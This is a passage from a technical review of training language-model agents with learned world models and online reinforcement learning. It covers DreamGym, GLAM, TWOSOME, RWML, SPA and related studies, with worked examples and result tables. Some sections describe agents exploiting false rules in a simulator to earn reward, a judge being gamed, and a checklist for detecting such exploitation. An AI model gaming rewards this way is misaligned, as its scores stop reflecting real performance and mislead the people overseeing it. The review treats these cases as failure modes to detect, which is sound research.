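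|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real transitions | 69.5% | 64.2% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 63.9% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions | 70.9% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym had lower success rates than agents trained in the real environment in all six comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. Adding 5,000 real transitions improved all six results and brought the average slightly above that of real training. The agents seem to have learned a lot in DreamGym that carried over, but also to have needed real experience to close the gap. Success rates alone can't show whether that experience corrected false beliefs or taught the agents something else.

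The WebArena result is less informative because the baseline, training in WebArena itself, was weak. Resetting its websites and collecting enough attempts is difficult. The paper's text says that agents trained in DreamGym succeeded more than 30 percent of the time, but the success rates it reports range from 9.1 to 14.5 percent. The abstract's claim of an improvement of over 30 percent is correct if the improvement is relative.

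The paper lists "0" real transitions for agents trained only in DreamGym. This counts only the agent's own experience and leaves out the recordings of the real environments that DreamGym's model had already learned from. A developer without such recordings shouldn't expect the same results.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of DreamGym to see what they contributed. Success on WebShop fell from 63.9 to 55.8 percent without the reasoning step, and to 57.3 percent without the component that generates new tasks. This component favours tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because the agent learns the most from them. A false rule could distort this selection. While the agent is still discovering that DROP earns a reward, its results will be mixed, and DreamGym may generate more tasks of the same kind. Once DROP always earns a reward, the task will appear to be solved.

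### Learning from imagined steps in a table

MLAQ avoids changing the language model's parameters. Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Zero-Shot Optimal Decision-Making through Q-Learning*, have a language model imagine transitions, which MLAQ stores in memory. It then calculates a value, Q, for each action in each state by repeating this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

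Here r is the reward, γ reduces the value of later rewards, and α sets the size of each update. The maximum is over the actions available in the next state, s′. When MLAQ acts, it picks the action with the highest Q.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward for finishing the apple chore is 1. If the language model predicts that both DROP and PUTIN finish it, both get a Q of 1. MLAQ then tries DROP in the real environment, and the apple lands on the floor. It replaces the predicted transition with the real one and adds the discrepancy to the language model's prompt. The agent now has to pick up the apple and use PUTIN, so the Q of DROP falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and MLAQ will choose PUTIN next time. Correcting one stored transition is enough to change its choice, whereas an agent whose parameters have been trained to choose DROP needs more training.

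MLAQ also has the language model check its own proposed actions and predictions, although the model may repeat its mistakes when it does so. Chai and colleagues report that MLAQ found optimal solutions more than 90 percent of the time at most levels of difficulty, in block puzzles and in tasks for several robots. The baselines were other language-model agents, including RAP. None of them learned by reinforcement in the real environment, so the comparison doesn't test whether imagined experience is as good as real experience. MLAQ also kept its memory as it moved from easier tasks to harder ones, an advantage the other agents didn't have.

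### Comparing the safeguards

Storing the state in a database stops M from forgetting changes or inventing them. In LOGIGEN, language models write the rules of a business and turn them into database tables and *triggers*, small programs that block forbidden changes and make automatic ones. The reward then depends on the database:

progress = 1 − remaining differences from the target / differences at the start

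If there are four differences at the start and an action removes one, progress rises from 0 to 0.25. An action that reduces progress loses some of its advantage, even if the whole attempt succeeds. However, the database applies a false rule as reliably as a true one. If a language model writes that DROP places the apple in the bin, the agent earns a reward for DROP every time. A person can at least find and correct the rule, as with PDDL.

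Real trajectories can correct errors that nobody anticipated, but only if they include the relevant action. Recordings of a skilled agent may never show an apple dropped over a bin. The 5,000 transitions in DreamGym's last stage are more useful in this respect because they come from the trained agent and include any habits it has picked up.

Updating M along with the agent helps only if the updates contain real outcomes. DreamGym adds its own generated transitions to the memory from which it retrieves examples. This keeps the examples close to what the agent is currently doing, but DreamGym could later retrieve a false transition as evidence for the same false prediction. MLAQ avoids this problem because its corrections come from the real environment. WebEvolver, a web agent from 2025, also updates its world model along with the agent.

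The builder can also stop training when results in the real environment stop improving. In the LOGIGEN experiment, the tests with GPT-4.1 gave a reason to stop at step 700, but training reward didn't. Stopping early doesn't correct the agent, but it works even if the builder doesn't know what the agent is exploiting. The final evaluation should use different tasks from those used to decide when to stop, because the version that scored best on the earlier tasks may have done so partly by chance.

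### Signs of exploitation

These checks need regular tests in the real environment, and saved copies of the agent to return to.

- Success inside M rises while success in the real environment stalls or falls. With 100 test tasks, a fall from 70 to 60 percent could easily be chance. With 400, it probably isn't.
- One action or phrase appears in a rapidly growing share of successful attempts. Replaying a few of them in the real environment will show whether it works there.
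- The agent does much worse when another language model, or the same one at a higher temperature, takes over M's role. A stable score is only weak reassurance, since different models can share an error.
- A task that the agent usually failed becomes one that it always solves within a few updates. It may have learned the task, or it may have found a false rule.
- M reports success although its record lacks the fact that the goal requires, such as INSIDE(apple, bin). A program can check this after every attempt, but it can't detect a case where M has recorded the false fact as well.

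## Grounding a language-model agent by online reinforcement learning

*Online reinforcement learning* updates an agent from the rewards it earns while it acts. An agent that trains in the environment where it will work can't earn a reward from the language model's mistakes. In VirtualHome, for example, dropping the apple over the bin earns nothing. In the systems below, the language model is the policy, so the updates change which actions it chooses. They may or may not change what it would predict if asked.

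### How GLAM chooses an action

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced GLAM, short for Grounded Language Models, the starting point for much of the later work. It repeats these steps:

1. A program describes the situation in text. The prompt lists the possible actions, the goal (such as "go to the green ball"), the last three observations and the last two actions. An observation might read "You see a green ball 3 steps forward".
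2. The language model computes how probable each permitted action's name is as the next piece of text.
3. A program rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, then draws an action at random according to them.
4. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation and a reward.
5. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm updates the language model's parameters and a *value estimate*, the reward the agent expects from its present situation onwards. A small network attached to the language model produces this estimate.

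A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The probability of an action's name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(name | prompt) = p(token₁ | prompt) × p(token₂ | prompt, token₁) × …

SayCan scores its skills in the same way but never updates the language model. GLAM updates the model with PPO, a *policy-gradient* method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less.

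### One update with three actions

Suppose the agent is holding the apple over the open bin and has three possible actions. It happens to draw "put the apple in the bin", finishes the task and earns a reward of 1. If the value estimate was 0.4, the result was better than expected:

advantage = reward − value estimate = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

A simple policy-gradient rule changes each action's score, the logarithm of its probability, by:

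change = learning rate × advantage × (chosen − probability)

Here "chosen" is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. To get the new probabilities, a program multiplies each old one by e^change and rescales the results. With a learning rate of 0.3, the update looks like this:

| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the apple | 0.60 | −0.108 | 0.55 |
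| Put the apple in the bin | 0.30 | +0.126 | 0.35 |
| Close the bin | 0.10 | −0.018 | 0.10 |

The value estimate also rises from 0.4 towards 1. If the agent had dropped the apple instead and never completed the task, the advantage would have been −0.4. The same rule would then have lowered the probability of dropping it to 0.58 and raised the probability of putting it in the bin to 0.32.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a common setting, raising a successful action's probability more than 20 percent above its old value doesn't further improve the training objective, so little would push a probability of 0.30 past 0.36.

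The table is a simplification, because a language model doesn't store a separate score for each action in each situation. Its parameters affect every situation, so an update about the apple may also change what the agent does with a banana or a cup. That can help the agent cope with new objects, but it can also spread a habit to situations where it doesn't work.

### What GLAM learned

Carta and colleagues tested GLAM in BabyAI-Text, a text version of a grid world with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent could turn left or right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Its tasks were to go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, do two of these things in order, or unlock a door. Each room also held eight objects irrelevant to the task. The agent earned a reward only for completing the task, and the reward was larger if it finished sooner.

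The main agent was the 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5, a Google language model. It trained for 1.5 million steps, in four runs. Its success rate reached 80 percent after about 250,000 steps and 90 percent after about 600,000. An agent with the same architecture but almost no pretraining and a small network designed for text games both stayed below 20 percent. Another small network, which received the grid as numbers instead of text, reached almost 40 percent.

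Part of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from the action names. When Carta and colleagues kept the pretrained model but replaced its word outputs with six untrained outputs, one for each action, it took about 250,000 steps on the simplest task to outperform networks without pretraining. They also compared models with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and the smallest learned much less well.

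The trained agent then faced changes it had not met in training. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | After training | Before training | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, no change | 89% | 11% | 15% |
| Objects with unfamiliar names, such as "tree" | 87% | 9% | 15% |
| Objects with invented names, such as "faze dax" | 88% | 11% | 15% |
| Pick up one object, then another | 12% | 2% | 5% |
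| Actions renamed with synonyms | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| Going to an object, all text in French | 2% | 3% | 30% |

These figures come mostly from the paper's appendix, and a few differ from its main text, which reports a 13 percent drop for invented names. Either way, the agent did well with new objects but badly when "go forward" became "move ahead". Carta and colleagues take the 12 percent as a sign that training helped with synonyms, because the untrained model did even worse. However, random actions did at least as well as the trained agent.

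Despite the 89 percent average, the agent never found a reliable way to unlock doors, which requires fetching a key of the right colour and using "toggle". The averages appear to give extra weight to easy tasks, because the agent finishes them sooner and so attempts more of them.

Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the task of going to an object. The agent trained by reinforcement learning for 400,000 steps succeeded 82 percent of the time. An agent trained to imitate 400,000 moves by a program that always succeeds did so 73 percent of the time, and one trained to imitate moves by the reinforcement-learning agent, 69 percent. With invented names, the three agents succeeded 74, 63 and 70 percent of the time. The program's recorded moves probably include few mistakes to recover from, which would explain why its imitator did worse than the reinforcement-learning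 agent.

### Actions with longer names

Multiplying token probabilities puts long action names at a disadvantage. If every word has a probability of 0.5, "drop the apple" scores 0.5³, or 0.125, while "put the apple in the bin" scores 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. The agent would start out eight times as likely to drop the apple because that name is shorter. GLAM largely avoided this problem because its action names were all about the same length.

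Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, address the problem in a system called TWOSOME. It takes an average over the words:

score(action) = p(name)^(1 / number of words)

Both apple actions would then score 0.5. Tan and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens, but this overcorrects when a word has several tokens. Once the model has written "tom", the "ato" that completes "tomato" is nearly certain, so counting it separately makes the name look too probable.

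In one of the paper's worked examples, set in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agent is holding a whole tomato and should take it to the cutting board. A fifth action, with a probability close to zero, is left out here.

| Action | Words | Probability of the name | Share without averaging | Share with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the tomato on the cutting board | 7 | 0.51% | 58% | 57% |
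| Serve the dish | 3 | 0.27% | 31% | 17% |
| Take the bowl | 3 | 0.07% | 8% | 11% |
| Pick up the tomato | 4 | 0.03% | 3% | 16% |

Averaging nearly halves the chance of serving an unchopped tomato. This matters during training because the game penalises a wrong delivery, and an agent that makes this mistake several times may learn never to pick up the tomato.

Tan and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to make two salads in Overcooked and do two chores in VirtualHome. The table shows final success rates over three runs. The last column gives the results for a small network trained with PPO, which in VirtualHome could choose only from actions relevant to the chore.

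| Task | LLaMA before training | Trained without averaging | Trained with word averaging | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heat a pancake | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Snacks in front of the television | 45% | 67% | 100% | 33% |

The averages of 67 percent mean that one run in three failed completely. With so few runs, the table is better evidence that averaging over words improves training stability than that it always leads to success.

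The last chore involves the same kind of constraint as the toothpaste in the experiment by Borro and colleagues. The agent arrives in the living room with milk in one hand and chips in the other, so it must put something down to free a hand before it can switch on the television. After training, it always put something down first.

### Learning the prompt along with the task

An agent can learn to succeed with one way of describing the world and do worse with another. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, wrote four prompts that contained the same information. The first listed the actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines, the second changed their order, the third put each part between code-style tags, and the fourth was written as ordinary prose. They trained agents for 500,000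 steps on BabyAI-Text and on a game about tidying a house.

In the tidying game, two Flan-T5 models trained only on the first prompt succeeded with that prompt more than 90 percent of the time, up from at most 45 percent before training. Changing the wording lowered the success rate by more than 30 points in some cases. Larger models had the same problem. LLaMA-7B scored 90 percent with the prompt it had trained on and 72 to 79 percent with the other three. In one example, an agent given the tagged prompt went back and forth between two useless actions four times before doing the chore.

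The models' internal signals may explain this. Aissi and colleagues measured how similar these signals were between pairs of descriptions, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Different situations described in the same format scored about 0.99, while the same situation described in two formats scored only about 0.4 to 0.55. Reinforcement learning hardly changed either number.

Training on all four prompts made the results more even, but the agents did worse than an agent trained and tested on the same single prompt. A better remedy was to train on one prompt and penalise the model for representing the same situation differently in different formats. On a fifth prompt that no agent had seen, the smallest model succeeded 92 percent of the time with this method, compared with 77 percent after training on all four. The two larger models improved by 6 and 10 points.

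A builder can check for this problem with little effort by rewording the prompt and rerunning the same tasks. If the success rate falls, the agent has tied some of what it learned to the wording, and a routine change to the software that writes the prompts could break it.

### Success and corrected beliefs

Suppose two agents both learn to use PUTIN. One has learned that a dropped apple lands outside the bin. The other has only learned to prefer the words "put the apple in the bin" in this situation, and would still predict, if asked, that DROP works. They earn the same rewards, so training on those rewards does not push the second agent to learn what the first has learned.

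Carta and colleagues define grounding broadly, as using symbols to model, predict and control what happens in an environment, but their success rates measure only control. In the experiment that comes closest to correcting a false belief, they swapped two actions, so that "turn left" made the agent turn right and "turn right" made it turn left. The agent did worse at first, as one would expect if the model had already learned what "left" means, but then learned about as fast as in the ordinary game. This is good evidence that rewards can overcome a wrong expectation in the policy. But nobody tested whether the trained model could predict which way the agent would face after "turn left", so it is unclear whether it learned the new rule or only learned to write "turn left" whenever the goal is on the right.

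In TWOSOME, Tan and colleagues trained an agent only on heating a pancake, then tested it on the chore with the snacks and the television. It succeeded 97 percent of the time. Heating a pancake never requires the agent to free a hand before using a switch, so the training can't have taught it that rule directly. It may have become better at choosing useful actions in general. The size of the improvement over the untrained model is uncertain, because that model scored 4 percent in this comparison but 45 percent in the main experiment.

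Aissi and colleagues questioned a model before and after training. In one set of questions, they asked which object suits a household activity, for example whether washing clothes calls for a highlighter, crackers, laundry detergent or a cupcake. In the other, they described a series of actions and asked how many objects ended up in a certain place.

| Training | Choosing the right object | Counting objects |
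|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 8.8% |
| One prompt | 49.0% | 13.4% |
| All four prompts | 50.2% | 25.3% |
| One prompt, with the penalty for differing representations | 63.2% | 51.6% |

Ordinary training on one prompt more than doubled success in the tidying game but left the first score almost unchanged. Aissi and colleagues conclude that such training changes what the model knows only superficially. The result fits the distinction between acting well and predicting well, but it doesn't test the common-sense errors that matter to a planner. A model can know that detergent is for washing without knowing what an action does in this game. The counting questions come closer, since the model has to track where objects go.

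The questions were also worded differently from the training prompt. A model that depends heavily on wording might have learned the answer and still fail to give it. This could explain part of the gain from the penalty, which makes the model less sensitive to format. A fairer test would use questions about the outcomes of actions, such as where the apple is after DROP, worded both in the training format and in a new one.

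The builder can also test the belief by giving the agent a new goal that depends on the same fact. If the goal is now to get the apple onto the floor beside the bin, an agent that has learned what DROP does should use it, while one that has only learned to avoid DROP would struggle.

An agent that will only repeat the chores it trained on may not need correct predictions. But a builder who uses the trained model as M in a tree search should audit its predictions again, because there is no reason to assume that they improved along with its success rate.

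One way to connect the two is to make prediction part of the reward. In *WMLLM*, a system for designing molecules, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) require the agent to predict each candidate's properties before an evaluator measures them. The reward for a step is:

reward = (1 − α) × quality of the candidate + α × (1 − prediction error)

The setting α controls how much accuracy counts. The agent found better molecules on average than six other methods under the same limit of 3,000 evaluations. However, the test used molecules rather than household objects, and better molecules don't by themselves prove better predictions. The rule also lets an agent raise its accuracy by proposing candidates that are easy to predict. And since only the best step in each attempt determines the final reward, wrong predictions at other steps aren't penalized.

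### Larger models, longer tasks and fewer options

Newer experiments use larger models and longer tasks. LOGIGEN's customer-service agent has about 40 times as many parameters as GLAM's main agent, and some agents in the DreamGym study practised on working copies of websites.

Training can make an agent less likely to try different things. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained four small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle. They measured how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of eight did. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

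| Puzzle | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Best of eight, before | Best of eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 25.6% | 47.3% | 34.0% |
| Frozen lake | 17.2% | 22.1% | 49.2% | 30.7% |
| Sudoku | 1.6% | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |

Before training, giving the agent eight attempts at a Sokoban puzzle instead of one nearly tripled its chance of solving it. After training, the extra attempts added only about 8 points, so the agent was mostly repeating the same approach. Chen and colleagues call this *exploration collapse*, and it did not occur in every case. The best-of-eight score on the frozen lake fell for all four models, but on Sokoban it rose for two of them. In ALFWorld and the WebShop online store, training improved both the single-attempt and best-of-eight scores.

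Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned much lower probability to the symbols that represent a Sokoban board than to the plain English of ALFWorld. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the description raised the model's Sokoban score after training from 25.6 to 52.7 percent, but lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter model. Training on state prediction before reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score further, to 59.8 percent.

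A larger model can outperform smaller ones even when only the smaller ones have been trained on the task. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues didn't train, solved 45.8 percent of the Sokoban puzzles on one attempt, far more than any of the four small models solved after ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers should therefore try a larger model before paying to train a small one.

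### What practice costs

Learning from real rewards takes many actions. If each one took ten seconds in a real kitchen, GLAM's 1.5 million steps would take about 174 days without a break. TWOSOME needed about 80,000 steps for the harder salad, while the small network needed more than 500,000. But the language model uses much more computing power per step, because it has to score every available action. Tan and colleagues say that training a small network from scratch takes far less time and computing power. The language model is therefore most attractive when computing power is plentiful but the number of real actions must be kept low.

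Some of those actions will do damage. An agent that believes a wool jumper survives a hot wash can learn otherwise only by ruining jumpers, and a single failure changes its probabilities only slightly, as in the example with the apple. All the agents described here trained in simulators or games, where a broken plate does no real harm. That training fits the agent's beliefs to the simulator's rules, which may differ from those of the house where it is later used.

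Learning is also difficult when rewards come only at the end of a task. If a task requires five particular choices and the agent makes each one 10 percent of the time, only one attempt in 100,000 earns a reward. This is probably why GLAM failed with locked doors. TWOSOME also received a reward only at the end of its household chores, but LLaMA already completed them 45 and 81 percent of the time, so it had successes to learn from. In Overcooked, the agent also earned a reward of 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient. Intermediate rewards help, but the builder has to know which steps lead to success.

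Training a model on one environment can erode its other abilities. Tan and colleagues limited this risk by leaving LLaMA's original parameters unchanged and training about 4 million additional ones, which a builder can later remove. On three general tests of reasoning and common sense, the trained models scored the same as the original or 1 point higher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the score fell from 33 percent to 32 after training on the pancake chore and to 30 after training on the television chore. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the larger drop removes more than a third of the model's margin over guessing, though Tan and colleagues don't consider the loss significant.

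The model's prior beliefs also determine which actions it tries. GLAM could unlearn the meaning of "turn left" because it used both turns often and soon saw the results. An action that starts with a very low probability is rarely tried, so the agent has little chance to learn what it does. Tan and colleagues used this effect by naming the chopping action "chop nothing" while the agent had nothing to chop, which lowered its starting probability to about 0.02 percent. At that rate, the agent would try it about once in 5,000 visits to the same situation, which saves time only if the action is useless.

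## Training the language model to predict the environment

When an agent fails a chore, a reward of zero doesn't show which prediction was wrong, but a recording of the attempt can show it. If the agent drops the apple over the bin and the next observation reads "The apple is beside the bin", M should have predicted that sentence as the result of DROP. Training on recorded transitions corrects M's predictions directly, whereas GLAM learns only which actions lead to reward.

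Each training example contains the history so far, the agent's action and the result. In *supervised training*, the model learns to reproduce the recorded result one token at a time, by minimising:

loss = −Σ ln p(token | history, action, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model gives "beside" a probability of 0.1 after "The apple is". That token adds 2.3 to the loss, and training makes "beside" more likely. The loss is the same whether the model gave a higher probability to "in", which is false, or to "next to", which is true. The model therefore learns the environment's wording along with its rules from supervised training.

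The alternative is to reward the model for accurate predictions. The model writes a whole prediction, often after some reasoning, and a program scores it against the recording. A good scoring program can accept a correct paraphrase. With either method, the recordings have to include the action whose outcome the model gets wrong.

### Prompted and trained predictions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used supervised training in five text environments. Two of them, ALFWorld and WebShop, also appear in the DreamGym study. SciWorld simulates simple science experiments, TextWorld generates text adventures, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of software tools. GPT-4o acted in the first four, producing 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and 40,000 in each of the others. The team kept GPT-4o's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. StableToolBench supplied 160,000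 single tool calls.

The table shows how often a model's prediction exactly matched the recorded state and reward.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

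A small trained model beat every prompted model in all five environments, but its lead overstates what it learned about the world, because prompted models also lose points for wording. Giving GPT-5 three examples raised its ALFWorld score from 35.1 to 67.1 percent. Three examples can show how the game phrases its messages but cover few of its rules, so much of that gain probably came from matching the wording. To find out how many of Claude's errors were false beliefs, someone would have to score the individual facts in its answers.

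The trained model's score of 99.9 percent on ALFWorld also depends on information that a household robot wouldn't have. At the start of each task, the world model received a list of everything in the house, including the contents of closed cupboards, so it had to keep track of objects but never had to guess where they were. In the published example of SciWorld's starting description, the entries for the kitchen and the living room describe the bathroom instead. If the prompted models received the same text, some of their errors may have come from relying on it.

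Prediction accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off after about 20,000 training trajectories, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones in the more structured environments. WebShop needed about 70,000 trajectories, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples. Someone building a planner for one house with a fixed set of actions may therefore need much less data than someone building a web agent.

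### Replaying plans from the trained model

Li and colleagues had seven agents act inside the trained Qwen model, then replayed their actions in the real environments. The average consistency ratio, which divides success on replay by success when acting directly in the real environments, was 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.92 for TextWorld, 0.91 for SciWorld and 0.67 for WebShop. These figures divide one average success rate by another, so agents that succeed often count for more. Averaging the seven separate ratios for WebShop gives 0.59, because GPT-4o-mini's was 0.16.

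Most of the difficulty in WebShop came from the search results, since a model can't predict what a shop has in stock. When the rollout started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Searching a shop is harmless, so a planner can get the results from the real site and use M only for the later steps.

A plan that succeeds inside the model can also fail in the real environment. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini won every game inside the trained model, but only 69 percent of those action sequences worked when replayed in the real games. When it played the real games directly, it won 97 percent of them.

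Li and colleagues think weaker agents did badly because they took actions that GPT-4o had rarely taken in the training data. To test this in SciWorld, they trained one model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. They conclude that varied behaviour in the data is crucial.

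The other results are less clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.82, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75 even though the mixture contained Claude's own trajectories. For the four agents outside the mixture, average success on replay barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 percent, while success inside the model rose from 25.9 to 43.5 percent. These agents succeeded 37.2 percent of the time when acting directly, so the model underestimated their success before training on the varied data and overestimated it afterwards. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence for recording varied behaviour.

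### Checking a purchase before making it

In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues had the trained world model predict the result first. The agent bought the product only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. They limited these checks to 2, 4, 10 or 50 per task.

All seven agents did better with checks than without them, at every limit. GPT-4-turbo improved most, from 17.7 to 33.3 percent with up to two checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 61 to 65 percent with up to four. Raising the limit didn't always help further. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo fell to 25.6 percent and Claude to 62, although GPT-4o reached its best score. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks lengthen the history and push the agent into situations that the world model hasn't learned.

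With 200 test tasks, many of these gains amount to only a few purchases. The agreement across agents is more convincing than any single gain, but it doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. Rejecting a purchase makes the agent look at more products, which could help even if the rejections were random. Comparing the checker with random rejections would show how much the predictions contributed.

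### Rewarding accurate predictions

*RLVR-World* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the text games that GPT-4 had struggled with. The model first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, then trained with GRPO. One version rewarded the model only when its whole prediction was correct, and the other used a reward tailored to the structure of the task.

| Training | State unchanged | State changed | All transitions |
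|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Then rewards for fully correct predictions | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| Then tailored rewards, instead | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |

Training with rewards raised accuracy by 35 to 45 points when the action changed nothing, but by only 9 to 10 when it changed something. The overall scores imply that about 59 percent of the test transitions left the state unchanged. A program that always predicted "no change" would therefore be right about 59 percent of the time, assuming the game's score also stayed the same in those transitions. That is more accurate than the model trained with the simple reward and only four points below the best model.

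Reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to copy the old state, because copying earns a reward in most cases. The model must have learned more than copying, since it also got better at predicting changes. But the overall gain of up to 30 points is weak evidence of how well it would predict the effect of DROP.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using as the reward the model's F1 score on only the items that changed on a web page. Average F1 rose from 49.9 to 65.1 percent. When a web agent used the model's predictions to choose between actions, its success rate rose from 12.1 to 14.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3 proposed the actions and scored the predicted results, so its mistakes may have limited the benefit.

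### Predicting before learning to act

In the experiments above, one model predicts and another acts. A single model can do both, first learning to predict the environment and then learning to choose actions. Researchers hope that learning to predict will improve the model's choices even if no planner uses its predictions.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an expert's recorded actions. At each step, the model proposes several other actions, and the system runs them and records what happens, such as the error message after entering an invalid date. The model learns to predict these results by supervised training, then learns to imitate the expert. It never receives a reward. However, the method needs an environment that the system can reset after each try.

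RWML, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), needs no expert. The model acts on its own, then practises predicting the results it recorded. A separate model turns the predicted and real results into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The reward is 1 if the distance between them is below a set limit, and 0 otherwise:

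distance = 1 − cosine similarity(predicted, real)

This accepts paraphrases, but it may also accept false predictions. "The apple is in the bin" and "the apple is beside the bin" are so similar that their embeddings could fall within the limit. The RWML paper reports a related weakness with tool responses, where embeddings were less sensitive to missing values and a measure of word overlap worked better. After prediction training, the agent succeeded at 32.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks when predictions were scored with embeddings, but at 14.5 or 3.6 percent, depending on the scoring, when a language model judged them. The judge also sometimes rewarded answers that merely exploited its weaknesses.

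Chen and colleagues used a method called SPA for state prediction in the earlier Sokoban experiment. Before each action, the model writes down the current state and the state it expects next. A program replaces both with the true states from the simulator, and the model trains on the corrected text before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also lists *Dyna-Mind* (2025) among methods that teach prediction and action to a single model.

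| Method | What the model predicts | Training signal for predictions | Task success without and with prediction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | Results of its own alternatives to an expert's actions | Recorded text, no reward | 80.5% and 85.9% (ALFWorld, imitation) |
| RWML | Results of its own actions | Reward for similar meaning | 81.0% and 87.9% (ALFWorld, reinforcement learning) |
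| SPA | Current and next states while it acts | True states, no reward | 27.6% and 70.9% (frozen lake, reinforcement learning) |

The rows use different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best. The Early Experience result is the most consistent. Zhang and colleagues tested three small models in eight environments, and prediction training improved performance in all 24 combinations, by 0.9 to 18.4 points. SPA's results come from single runs.

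### Why better predictions help, and when they don't

Learning to predict can temporarily make a model worse at acting. When the RWML study used supervised training on the same recordings, the agent's success on ALFWorld fell from 13.0 to 2.8 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 80.4 percent, about the same as reinforcement learning alone achieved. In SPA, success at Sokoban fell from 15.7 to 8.3 percent after the prediction stage and rose to 59.8 percent only after reinforcement learning. A builder should therefore judge prediction training by the agent's success after reinforcement learning.

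Supervised training also erased more of the model's general knowledge than RWML did. After training on ALFWorld, the model's score on a corrected version of the MMLU exam fell from 77.3 to 67.2 percent with supervised training and to 74.9 percent with RWML. This loss matters for a planner that relies on the model for facts outside its training environment.

Two comparisons suggest that the content of the predictions matters, not just the extra practice. In the RWML study, an agent trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting improved from 13.0 to just 15.1 percent on ALFWorld. In SPA, Chen and colleagues found that training a model on its own mistaken descriptions of states can be worse than not training it to predict. When they left the descriptions uncorrected, success at Sokoban reached only 39.2 percent, compared with 52.7 percent without the prediction stage.

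Zhang and colleagues found something similar with written explanations. In a second version of Early Experience, the model sees the results of the expert's action and an alternative, then explains why the expert's action was better. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success on WebShop from 47.3 to 58.2 percent. When the model instead wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing the results of alternatives, success fell to 25.0 percent. Invented reasons are a plausible cause of the drop, although the two kinds of explanation also differ in other ways.

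An agent can still succeed without accurate predictions. During SPA's reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the share of predicted states that matched the real ones rose from 31.9 percent to 46.6 percent, and the agent went on to solve 59.8 percent of the puzzles. It would be a poor choice of M for a tree search, because more than half of its predicted states were still wrong.

### Choosing which actions to record

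Chen and colleagues also compared training on recordings of the model's own actions with training on recordings of random ones. After five passes through the data and then reinforcement learning, the agent solved 59.8 percent of Sokoban puzzles when trained on its own actions and 20.2 percent when trained on random ones. After one pass, the figures were 29.2 and 0.1 percent.

The paper concludes that the recordings should come from a reasonably capable policy. But the recordings of random actions also replaced the model's reasoning with the same sentence about pushing the box to the target, whatever the action was. Training on that sentence may have caused some of the damage. A fairer test would have the model explain each random action after seeing its result.

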